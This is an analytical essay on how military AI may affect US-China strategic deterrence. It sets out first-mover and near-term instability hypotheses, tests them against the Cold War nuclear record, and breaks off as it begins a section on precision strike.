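# AI and Strategic Deterrence between the United States and China: First-Mover Advantage and Near-Term Instability

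## The US-China deterrence relationship and the two hypotheses

The United States and China are the world's two strongest military powers, and each uses strategic deterrence to keep the other from starting a major war. Strategic deterrence means preventing an attack on vital interests by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear weapons are the gravest part of the threat, and conventional forces (ships, aircraft, non-nuclear missiles) and cyber operations against computer networks make up the rest. Artificial intelligence is now entering all three, mostly as software that sorts intelligence, advises commanders, steers weapons or finds flaws in an opponent's networks.

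Two claims about new military technologies are common. The first is that the state that gets a technology first gains a lasting advantage. The second is that a new technology makes a rivalry more dangerous for a while, after which it becomes more stable. Both are plausible, but people often state them too loosely for any evidence to count against them. Testing them requires some knowledge of US and Chinese forces, a few definitions, and wording precise enough that evidence could show them to be wrong.

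### Two unequal arsenals

The United States has about six times as many usable nuclear warheads as China. The estimates below are for the start of 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at air bases | 1,770 | 34 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 586 |
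| Military stockpile (the two rows above) | 3,700 | 620 |
| Total, with retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 5,042 | 620 |

The United States has about fifty times as many deployed warheads as China, because China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is uncertain, since Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, base it partly on what American officials have told them.

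China's stockpile is growing quickly, though. It held about 290 warheads in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), and since 2020 China has dug some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. Perhaps 300 of those launchers have missiles assigned to them, and those missiles could deliver a little over 400 warheads.

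The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) notes that this would still be only about a quarter of the American stockpile. The projection may be too high, because it seems to extend the 2019 to 2023 growth rate in a straight line, and the Pentagon reported in 2025 that production had slowed. American intelligence has overestimated China's growth before. In 1984 it projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

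Specialists disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear force. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, argues that the size of the force has always followed Chinese leaders' view of their main adversary. Once that adversary was the United States, with its accurate weapons and missile defences, a small force no longer looked able to survive and strike back. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, a summary of Tong Zhao's argument, describes a wider aim of shaking American confidence in US dominance, based on a belief that apparent Chinese weakness invites American assertiveness. If Zhang is right, the buildup should slow once Chinese leaders trust their force to survive, whereas Zhao's account has no such natural stopping point.

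China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". The United States has made no such promise. It is uncertain how reliable China's pledge is. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Chinese leaders would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power.

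The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, judges that Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms, is the issue most likely to lead to armed conflict between the two countries. A nuclear exchange would probably grow out of a conventional war there, after weeks of rising tension, and American planners are preparing for that possibility. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, spoke of "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in such wars, according to a November account from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

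No treaty limits the American or Chinese nuclear arsenal. New START, which capped American and Russian forces at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 launchers each, expired in February 2026, leaving no binding cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. China was never a party, but the treaty limited the American force that China's arsenal has to be able to survive. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *The Aftermath* that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to submarines over many months, and double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles over several years. Beijing refuses to join disarmament talks while its arsenal is so much smaller, and in 2024 it broke off a dialogue on strategic stability because of American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

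### Punishment, denial and the second strike

A state can deter in two ways. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to inflict harm in return for an attack, for instance by destroying the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial is a threat to make the attack fail, as when Taiwan buys anti-ship missiles to sink an invasion fleet. In rough terms an attack looks worthwhile when

*p* × *G* > *C*,

where *p* is the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, *G* the value it puts on the prize, and *C* the cost it expects to bear. Denial lowers *p*. Punishment raises *C*. All three quantities sit in the attacker's head, so a well-armed defender can still fail to deter an attacker who misjudges them.

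The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work underlies much of nuclear strategy, added some conditions for deterrence to work. As Lonergan (2025) summarizes them in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the adversary has to understand the threat, believe it, and care about what it stands to lose. It also needs reassurance that it will escape punishment if it holds back. People tend to forget this last condition, but a state that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

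Nuclear punishment depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system to prevent or limit that retaliation. Chinese planners worry about counterforce and missile defence together, for reasons that a hypothetical force of 400 warheads can illustrate. No foreseeable missile defence could stop 400 warheads, but if a surprise attack had already destroyed 95 percent of them, it might stop most of the remaining 20 or so.

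In practice such an attack would be a desperate gamble. Kristensen and colleagues judge that no attacker could prevent all retaliation, because China can scatter launchers through tunnels across vast mountain ranges. China also has six ballistic missile submarines, which are meant to provide further insurance because they are hard to find.

Two countries are mutually vulnerable when each can devastate the other even after being struck first. China has sought this relationship with the United States for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank. American governments have declined to accept mutual vulnerability as the basis of the relationship, although a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2022) urged them to acknowledge it as "a fact and necessary policy". A volume by Santoro, Williams and colleagues (2022) examines the question, including what Washington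 might get in return and how the matter looks from Japan. Opponents fear that an open admission would embolden China to use conventional force and frighten allies who rely on American protection.

The reluctance is about policy more than fact. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's annual report on China describes the United States as increasingly vulnerable to the Chinese buildup. The Trump administration is planning Golden Dome, a missile shield with weapons in space, which the Federation of American Scientists considers incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability.

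Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side sees a gain in striking first (crisis stability) or in racing to build more arms (arms-race stability). The two can come apart. Two states might build at a furious pace while both forces stay safe from surprise attack, or they might freeze their arsenals at a level where whoever shoots first wins. Specialists see trouble on both counts between the United States and China: the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) relays warnings of an arms race and also of a crisis that escalates to nuclear war. Perceptions make it worse. Experts in each country watch the other side's changes closely and tend to overlook their own, as Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* notes. (The phrase "constructive strategic stability", which Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing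 Visit* discusses, is a diplomatic label from 2026 for the relationship as a whole and has little to do with the technical term.)

### Having it first and shooting first

A first-mover advantage comes from adopting a technology before others do, while a first-strike advantage comes from attacking before the other side does. The US Navy had a first-mover advantage in aircraft carriers, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to build a comparable carrier force but failed. Japan also adopted carriers early, but its raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941 exploited a first-strike advantage, since the surprise attack caught the American battleships at anchor.

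A technological lead can give a state the ability to strike first, as it would if that state were the first to develop a reliable way of finding hidden missiles. But many leads have no such effect. Better logistics software, for example, might help an army for years without giving anyone a reason to attack sooner.

### The first hypothesis and how it could fail

The first-mover advantage hypothesis is that the first state to discover and integrate a military technology keeps an advantage even after rivals adopt it. Integrating a technology means training units and developing doctrine and procedures to use it effectively in combat.

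An advantage here is something the technology lets the leader do to the rival, or stop the rival from doing. Examples would be winning battles with fewer losses or extracting a concession in a crisis. More patents, a larger budget or a higher test score count only if they lead to such a result.

An advantage counts as lasting if the leader still has it five years after the rival has fielded its own version or a countermeasure. The five-year threshold is a convention, and a ten-year threshold would yield fewer lasting advantages. If the rival takes ten years or more to respond, the leader has had a long and possibly very valuable lead, but this shows only that the technology spread slowly. It doesn't show whether having been first still helps once the rival has caught up.

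A first move is dated from a technology's integration, with the date of discovery noted separately. This choice matters for cases such as the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 and used it mainly to carry spotter planes for its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield with striking power of its own. Dating the first move from integration makes the carrier look like decent support for the hypothesis, whereas dating it from discovery would make Britain a first mover that fell behind, which counts against the hypothesis.

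If victory is the only evidence that a military has integrated a technology, then the claim that the first to integrate it wins is true by definition. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence of integration from before the contest, such as units in training, written doctrine, and full-scale exercises.

The first-mover hypothesis fails in a given case if moving first never brought an advantage, if the advantage disappears within five years of the rival's response, or if a later adopter overtakes the leader. Modern military AI is too recent to pass the full test, so any verdict on it will be provisional. For now, the best evidence is the gap between the dates at which the two countries field similar systems, and whether that gap is growing.

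### The second hypothesis and how it could fail

The near-term instability hypothesis is that adopting a new military technology raises the risk of war for a period, after which relations stabilise. Wars between nuclear powers are too rare to count, so the evidence has to come from events that make one more likely:

- crises in which either side threatens force or moves forces to back a threat;
- alerts, when a state raises the readiness of its nuclear forces;
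- arms building beyond what a state had planned before the technology appeared;
- preventive plans, meaning serious official proposals to attack now for fear of being weaker later.

These signs have to increase from their levels before adoption, and there has to be some reason to attribute the increase to AI. The second requirement is harder to meet. China began building its new silo fields in 2020, and Zhang dates the decision on the scale of the force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Golden Dome and the end of New START also encourage larger arsenals. A rising warhead count in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI is destabilising. Much better evidence would be planners adding launchers, or loosening the rules for firing them, because they fear what the other side's AI can find or disable.

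The dangerous period is over once the signs of instability have returned to their earlier level and stayed there for five years, while both countries still have the technology in service. If crises subside but the arsenals keep growing, the hypothesis is right about crisis stability but wrong about arms-race stability.

The hypothesis would be false if the signs never rose, or if they rose and never came down. The evidence on recent cases has a bias that is hard to remove. Records of alerts and preventive plans often stay secret for decades, so the present will probably look calmer than it is.

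### Money, organisation and the length of a lead

Neither hypothesis explains why some leads last and others vanish. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers an explanation, which he calls adoption capacity theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he writes that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires.

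The money question is how much each unit costs and whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technology tends to spread fast because companies everywhere have reason to copy it. Railways transformed how armies moved in the 19th century, but no country could hold a lead in them for long because merchants wanted railways too. Stealth aircraft are at the other extreme, since they are expensive, complex and useful only to militaries.

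Organisational change concerns what a military believes its main job to be, and whose careers would suffer if that changed. An innovation that helps a force do its existing job better suits the established powers, who can pay for it, but one that upends the job puts even rich ones at risk. Horowitz gives Project Maven and the X-47B as American examples. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses image recognition to sort drone video, met little resistance because it threatened no high-status occupation. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could land itself on a carrier, might have led to an armed, stealthy aircraft without a pilot, but the US Navy spent the money on a refuelling drone to support its piloted jets.

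Horowitz described two scenarios for AI. In one, the military uses of AI stay close to civilian products. Software is easy to copy, researchers publish their methods, and firms in many countries can soon follow the leader. The lead is therefore brief, and a great power's advantage depends on how well it reorganises around tools that everybody has. Germany in 1940 is the extreme example. Britain and France also had tanks, radios and aircraft, but only Germany had worked out how to combine them into a fast armoured offensive.

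In the other scenario, the most valuable military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart. The obvious candidate is a program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Its makers would need classified data, would have to harden it against hacking and deception, and might need more computing power than most states can afford. A rival would have to steal the design or reinvent it from what it could observe, so the first state to build one could hold a long lead.

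Horowitz did not choose between the two hypotheses in 2018. His later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, suggests that leads will probably be short for most uses of AI but could be larger for the rarer specialised systems. It makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, where being first might matter far more.

The theory gives no dates, which limits what it can predict, but it suggests examining training, promotion and budgets before algorithms. Perry World House took the same view in 2026, arguing that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than companies improve it. This is not independent support, because Horowitz has directed the centre. Slow absorption has mixed implications for the first hypothesis because it delays both the leader's integration of AI and the rival's response.

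Horowitz's argument also bears on the second hypothesis. Horowitz expects pressure to race even when rivals can copy advances quickly and nobody can fall far behind, because states feel they must race just to keep up. If copying is slow, they race because they fear a gap they cannot close. Each side is also likely to assume the worst, because the quality of a rival's software is harder to observe than the number of carriers in a shipyard.

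### Why "military AI" has no single effect

In an essay, Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that there is no one "deterrence" and no one "military AI", which is a reason to doubt any single verdict on how AI affects deterrence. Military AI covers at least four uses: intelligence analysis, advice to decision-makers, control of weapons (possibly including nuclear forces), and cyber operations. Lonergan then considers properties that these uses share and how each affects the conditions for deterrence.

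Autonomy, a system's ability to act without a human decision, can make a threat more believable because the adversary cannot count on a leader losing nerve. It also damages reassurance, because if nobody can call the system off, or the adversary suspects this, the adversary may not be safe even if it holds back. Speed and scale have similar effects. Fast retaliation, for example, is hard to block but also hard to halt.

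More accurate information and better prediction can make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on what the information is about. Wars often start from misjudgement, so knowing more about an opponent's forces and intentions should help, provided that the algorithms are reliable and their data unbiased. For example, a crisis becomes safer if a system correctly shows that China is not preparing to attack. But a system that correctly locates China's hidden missiles threatens China's second-strike capability.

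Secrecy complicates deterrence with AI. A state deters with capabilities that its adversary knows about, but demonstrating an algorithm may teach the adversary how to defeat it.

Lonergan also distinguishes deterring the development of AI from deterring its use. Development is harder to deter because a state would have to define a forbidden capability that does not exist yet and then detect when a rival is approaching it. Threatening a response to a particular use in a particular crisis is more practical. This matches experience with cyber operations, where great powers have largely failed to deter hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks.

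Lonergan offers these as plausible propositions for others to test, and the essay contains no tests of its own. Still, they are enough to rule out a single answer for AI as a whole. A lead in cyber operations could prove brief and dangerous while a lead in logistics proved long and harmless. Each technology therefore needs its own answers to the same four questions:

1. Who moved first, in discovery and in integration?
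2. How soon did the rival match the technology or offset it by other means?
3. What did the lead buy, in war or in bargaining, that the leader would not otherwise have had?
4. What raised the danger of war, and what later lowered it?

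## The American nuclear monopoly and what followed, 1945 to the 1970s

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and remained the only country with nuclear weapons until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Few military technologies have given one state so complete a lead from so clear a starting date. If moving first brings a lasting advantage, nuclear weapons should be one of the clearest examples.

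### From two bombs to tens of thousands

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had a small arsenal, with two bombs at the end of 1945 and 50 at the end of 1948, and only a few dozen bombers able to carry them. Its largest lead over the Soviet Union in absolute numbers came after the monopoly ended, because American factories produced warheads far faster than Soviet factories through the 1950s.

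| End of year | United States | Soviet Union | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 8 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 |

The American figures are official, and those up to 1961 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are all estimates. Those up to 1962 appear in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. Such estimates can be very inaccurate. The same table lists 110 American warheads for 1948, more than twice the official count.

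The United States had atomic bombs before it could reliably fight with them. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of the American bomber force, had his crews fly a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one completed the mission as planned. If the first move dates from when a country integrates the weapon into its forces, as it does in the test used here, the United States made it only around the time the Soviet Union detonated its own bomb.

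Survivable forces arrived about a decade later, and the United States had them first. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists 6 US warheads on intercontinental missiles at the end of 1959 and 952 at the end of 1964. The number on submarines rose from 34 in 1960 to 605 in 1964.

Soviet forces took longer to become safe from attack. In 1960 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote that Soviet bombers were "just sitting ducks", since crews needed six to eight hours merely to load them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) recounts how this changed during the 1960s, as the Soviet Union built more missiles, put them in hardened silos, and cut the time it needed to launch them in a crisis from hours to minutes.

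### Berlin, Korea and the case for preventive war

The Soviet Union challenged the monopoly directly in June 1948, when it blocked the land routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had struck Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Moscow did not lift the blockade for nearly a year. The United States kept its place in Berlin, but the airlift explains this at least as well as the atomic bomb does.

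The Korean War fits less well with the idea that nuclear weapons intimidate. In late 1950 China, which had no nuclear weapons, attacked American troops in Korea. Those troops were already fighting, so Chinese leaders had little reason to doubt that Washington cared about the outcome. By the end of that year the United States had 299 warheads and the Soviet Union, China's ally, had perhaps 5. The fighting ended in 1953 near the line where it had begun. Members of the Eisenhower administration later credited their nuclear threats with bringing about the armistice, but Stalin had died a few months earlier, and historians still disagree about which mattered more.

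The monopoly brought no agreement on atomic energy either. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control over fissionable materials and all dangerous nuclear work. According to one interpretation reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the plan failed because Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

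Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the United States lost its nuclear lead. NSC-68, a major strategy paper of April 1950, discussed a preventive attack and rejected it. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, argued for preventive war in a public speech, which the administration disowned. A few weeks later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that the Air Force could destroy the Soviet bomb sites if ordered to. President Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954 the administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

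Most of this talk came after the Soviet test, when Americans could see their lead shrinking, which fits the logic of preventive attack. The episode also shows that such proposals can gain wide attention without becoming policy. A few hundred bombs might have wrecked Soviet cities, but nobody could be confident that they would keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

Both superpowers later considered a preventive strike on China's bomb programme, but neither carried one out, according to Good Authority, a political science blog. In a statistical analysis of the years 1950 to 2000, Jung finds that a state becomes a likely target of preventive attack once it starts to develop nuclear weapons, and that states that already have them are the most likely attackers.

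### Why the monopoly coerced so little

In *Tempting Fate*, Avey counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between states without nuclear weapons. Pairs of non-nuclear states are far more numerous, so wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states were disproportionately common. However, nuclear states also tend to be great powers with armies abroad and many disputes, so the count cannot show that nuclear weapons themselves cause wars.

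Avey explains these wars by the costs of using nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike may destroy the thing in dispute, harm friends, bring new enemies into the war, or persuade other states to build bombs. A non-nuclear state can therefore fight or resist as long as it keeps the stakes low enough that those costs exceed the benefits of a strike. The theory implies that a non-nuclear state with stronger conventional forces must be more careful, because a serious threat gives its opponent more reason to use the bomb. The Berlin blockade fits this well. The Soviet Union had a very large army in Germany, yet it closed roads and did not attack the transport aircraft.

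Other scholars argue that a taboo against nuclear use lets non-nuclear states discount the threat. Avey finds this at best incomplete, since the leaders of such states often did take their opponent's arsenal into account. The taboo also explains little about 1948, when the only precedent was that the United States had used the bomb. A third explanation is that the weaker side often cares more about the outcome. American policy in occupied Germany, for example, alarmed Soviet leaders enough that they accepted considerable risk.

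Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring an adversary from acting but poor for compellence, which means making an adversary do something. Their argument would explain why Washington could hold on in Berlin but could not make Moscow reopen the roads into the city or make China withdraw its troops from Korea.

All of this evidence leaves out challenges that the monopoly prevented, since Avey studies disputes that were already under way. If Stalin ever gave up a plan to push further west because of the bomb, the American lead had a large effect that would not appear in any list of wars.

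### How long the advantage lasted

Long and Green summarize historians' disagreement about when American superiority stopped mattering. Richard Betts holds that after 1949 the United States never had the ability to limit Soviet retaliation. Daryl Press thinks any such ability was gone by the early 1960s. Marc Trachtenberg and Frank Gavin find that the Kennedy administration believed it had a nuclear edge until shortly before Kennedy's death in 1963, and made policy on that basis. Kennedy ordered a plan for a first strike after satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had no working force of long-range missiles.

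The first-mover advantage hypothesis fails the five-year test if Betts is right that the usable advantage ended with the monopoly. It passes if Trachtenberg and Gavin are right that the advantage lasted until 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. The documentary evidence better supports Trachtenberg and Gavin, whose view rests on what officials believed and did at the time.

Even so, moving first probably does not explain the American nuclear advantage in 1960. Most of that advantage came from warheads, bombers and missiles that the country had built in the previous ten years. If the United States had tested its first bomb in 1950, with the same economy, it might have had much the same advantage.

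### Crises until 1962, and fewer afterwards

At first glance, the early Cold War appears to support the near-term instability hypothesis. The years after 1945 brought the Berlin blockade, the Korean War, two crises over islands in the Taiwan Strait (1954–55 and 1958), a second Berlin crisis from 1958 to 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The superpowers then had no comparable confrontation until October 1973, when the United States raised its nuclear alert during an Arab-Israeli war. That gap of eleven years is more than twice the five that the hypothesis requires.

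It is less clear that the bomb caused the crises. The Cold War began at almost the same time as the nuclear age, so there is no earlier period of US-Soviet rivalry to compare with. Germany and Korea were divided countries with rival armies in them, and would have been dangerous even without the bomb. The Cuban crisis was the one most plausibly about the technology itself. The Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, and putting shorter-range ones in Cuba was a quick way to narrow the gap.

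There was no arms-race stability in this period. The Soviet stockpile grew almost sixfold between 1962 and 1975, and the world total did not peak until the mid-1980s, at more than 70,000 warheads, according to *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013).

The calm between the superpowers did not extend everywhere. Atwell and Logan (2026) find in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely than other pairs to fight each other indirectly. Vietnam and Afghanistan are the obvious examples, and a count of direct clashes excludes them.

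Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, combines a formal model with a new dataset on nuclear-armed states and concludes that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. The reasoning is that leaders avoid even small fights when any fight could turn into a race to launch first. A period of nuclear instability can therefore see little conventional war, though each war that did occur would carry a greater chance of catastrophe.

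Fear of a first strike also returned. A study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) describes how the KGB, worried about the Reagan administration's intentions, began Operation RYaN in 1981, a large effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Warning systems gave serious false alarms in the United States in 1979 and in the Soviet Union in 1983. The hypothesis therefore describes the 1960s better than the Cold War as a whole.

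### What might explain the calm

People usually credit four changes: silos, submarines, the hotline and arms control.

There is a fairly strong case that silos helped both sides preserve their ability to retaliate. They went into service at the right time, and a warhead has to land very close to destroy a hardened target. But silos protect missiles only while the attacker's accuracy is poor. By the late 1970s Americans worried that Soviet missiles could destroy the US land-based missile force. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) gives a sceptical account of how that fear grew. Faster launch procedures also helped both sides retaliate, but they left less time to recognise a false alarm.

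The case is even stronger for American submarines, because the Soviet Union had no comparable ability to find them. These submarines made a disarming strike on the United States implausible from the early 1960s. Soviet submarines were much less safe during that decade.

Of the possible explanations for the decade of fewer crises, the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow, has the weakest evidence. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Berlin and Cuban crises were over. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain the movements of American aircraft to Soviet leaders. That exchange may have prevented a misunderstanding, but it cannot account for the whole decade.

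Arms control came too late to have started the calm, though it may have prolonged it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, dates from 1972. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, credit such agreements with making war less likely, but they offer only a short history and do not test the claim. Stability may even have led to the treaties. One argument in Hatz's review is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

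Politics is a serious alternative to all four explanations. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the flow of refugees that had driven the second Berlin crisis stopped. The leaders who went through the Cuban crisis also had reason to avoid another, however their missiles were based.

### What the statistical studies found

Comparing many nuclear states is one way to get around the peculiarities of the US-Soviet case. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009) tests whether states behave differently the longer they have had the bomb. It uses data on militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and examines reciprocation, meaning whether the target of a military challenge responds with military action of its own.

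Using several statistical models and illustrative cases, Horowitz finds that states that have just acquired nuclear weapons are significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges and to have their own challenges reciprocated. The effect reverses over time. This is the most direct statistical support for the near-term instability hypothesis, although it concerns how disputes unfold, not how often wars begin. It is also hard to tell how much of the change is due to learning, because fewer than a dozen states have ever had the bomb and their forces became safer as they gained experience.

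The danger may start even before a state has a nuclear weapon. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examine all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and find that states with nuclear programmes are more prone to crises. Once a state has the weapons, its opponents are more restrained in using violence against it, but it faces crises about as often as before.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, are more sceptical. They found that a computational error had greatly inflated an earlier estimate that two nuclear-armed states are about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Using methods they consider more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight wars, and do not have significantly more or less low-level conflict. Pairs in which only one state has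 nuclear weapons have more low-level conflict, apparently because states widen their interests once armed, but they do not have more wars.

There could easily be a real effect even though the result is not statistically significant. Avey counts at most two wars between nuclear-armed states, both small: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999. With so few events, a moderate pacifying effect would be hard to detect, though the data can rule out an implausibly large one.

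The emboldening effect found in one-sided pairs is also less robust under other reasonable ways of analyzing the data. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a reanalysis of the same study, traces the finding to the choice to include every pair of states in the world and pool them all in one regression. Pairs such as Bolivia and Nepal have almost no occasion to fight, so comparing them with the superpowers can mislead.

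Together, the studies modestly support the idea that states get into more disputes for a time after acquiring nuclear weapons. They provide much less evidence about whether mutual deterrence then prevents war.

### The submarines that were not hidden

The main objection to the view that the nuclear balance stabilised is that the Soviet second strike was less secure than most people believed. Long and Green document how the United States kept looking for Soviet nuclear forces after both sides' forces had supposedly become invulnerable.

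The best evidence concerns submarines. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain and cross the Atlantic to come within range of American cities. The US Navy had laid hydrophones on the seabed to detect them. At a certain depth, sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss because differences in temperature and pressure keep bending it back into the same layer of water. The hydrophones gave a rough position, and a quiet American submarine then found the Soviet one and followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. Trailing was so common that American submarines collided with the Soviet ones they were following at least three times in 1970.

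The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Those waters were too shallow for long-distance listening, and Soviet warships could protect the submarines there. The US Navy adapted with portable listening arrays and, reportedly, taps on undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

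The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. A 1985 presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack them, aiming for the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Intercepted radio signals probably helped to locate some. But the relevant pages of an official intelligence history are still secret, and a stealthy drone meant to follow the missiles never entered service. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but notes how often Long and Green rely on words such as "likely" and "could have".

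Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have worked. An attacker has to do more than find the weapons, and they take no position on the other steps. Their argument still does not fit easily with the usual explanation of the calm, because the Navy was most successful at trailing Soviet submarines during that calm, in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Either Soviet leaders did not know how exposed their submarines were, or the rest of their force was enough to reassure them.

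A mixture seems most likely. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads in silos, which made up for the vulnerability of some of its submarines, and a Soviet spy ring inside the US Navy eventually revealed how vulnerable they were. Moscow responded by moving its submarines rather than attacking. That suggests stability can survive one side's intelligence successes, at least when the other side has a large and varied arsenal and time to adapt.

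Long and Green argue that the ability to find, track and surprise an opponent's weapons is a better measure of nuclear superiority than warhead counts. By that measure, the United States may have kept an edge long after the Soviet Union matched its arsenal. Any such edge came from developing new ways to search for Soviet weapons every few years, and being the first mover in 1945 helped little with that.

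### Why AI may be different

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear case. Many of them also list differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is general-purpose, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to detect or count than missiles. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes quickly while nuclear weapons evolved over decades, so the systems an agreement covers may be out of date by the time negotiators finish it.

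A lead in military AI would be harder to see than the American nuclear monopoly was, which would make it less useful for coercion. In 1945 everyone knew who had the bomb, and in 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test within days. Beijing would have no comparable sign that an American battle-management program had started to work, nor would Washington have one that China had copied it.

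The nuclear rivalry became more stable, to the extent that it did, partly because both sides could build forces that were hard to destroy, such as missiles in concrete silos and on submarines. It is not obvious what would similarly protect against a faster targeting system or an automated cyberattack, and AI that helps to find hidden missiles would make those forces easier to destroy.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as second strike and shows the danger of proposals like the Baruch Plan, which look to a rival like a permanent disadvantage. It is a much weaker basis for prediction. The superpower nuclear rivalry happened only once, so no one can test how it would have gone without the Berlin Wall or with worse luck in the Cuban missile crisis. The two sides also had about 20 years to move from the first bombs to forces that could survive an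 attack. Military AI may go through several generations in the same length of time, each with its own period of adjustment.

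## The American lead in precision weapons and stealth, and China's response

By the 1970s the Soviet Union was catching up with the American nuclear arsenal, and it had far more tanks in Europe. The Pentagon hoped to offset Soviet numbers with weapons so accurate that a single bomb could reliably destroy a tank or a bridge. That effort gave the United States another long lead, and China has spent about three decades responding to it.

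### How precision strike works

A precision-strike system has three parts. Sensors on satellites, aircraft and the ground find a target. Networks pass its position to a commander and then to a weapon. A guided bomb or missile then steers to that position using reflected laser light, satellite navigation signals or its own sensors. Soviet officers, who followed the American work closely, called the combination a reconnaissance-strike complex.

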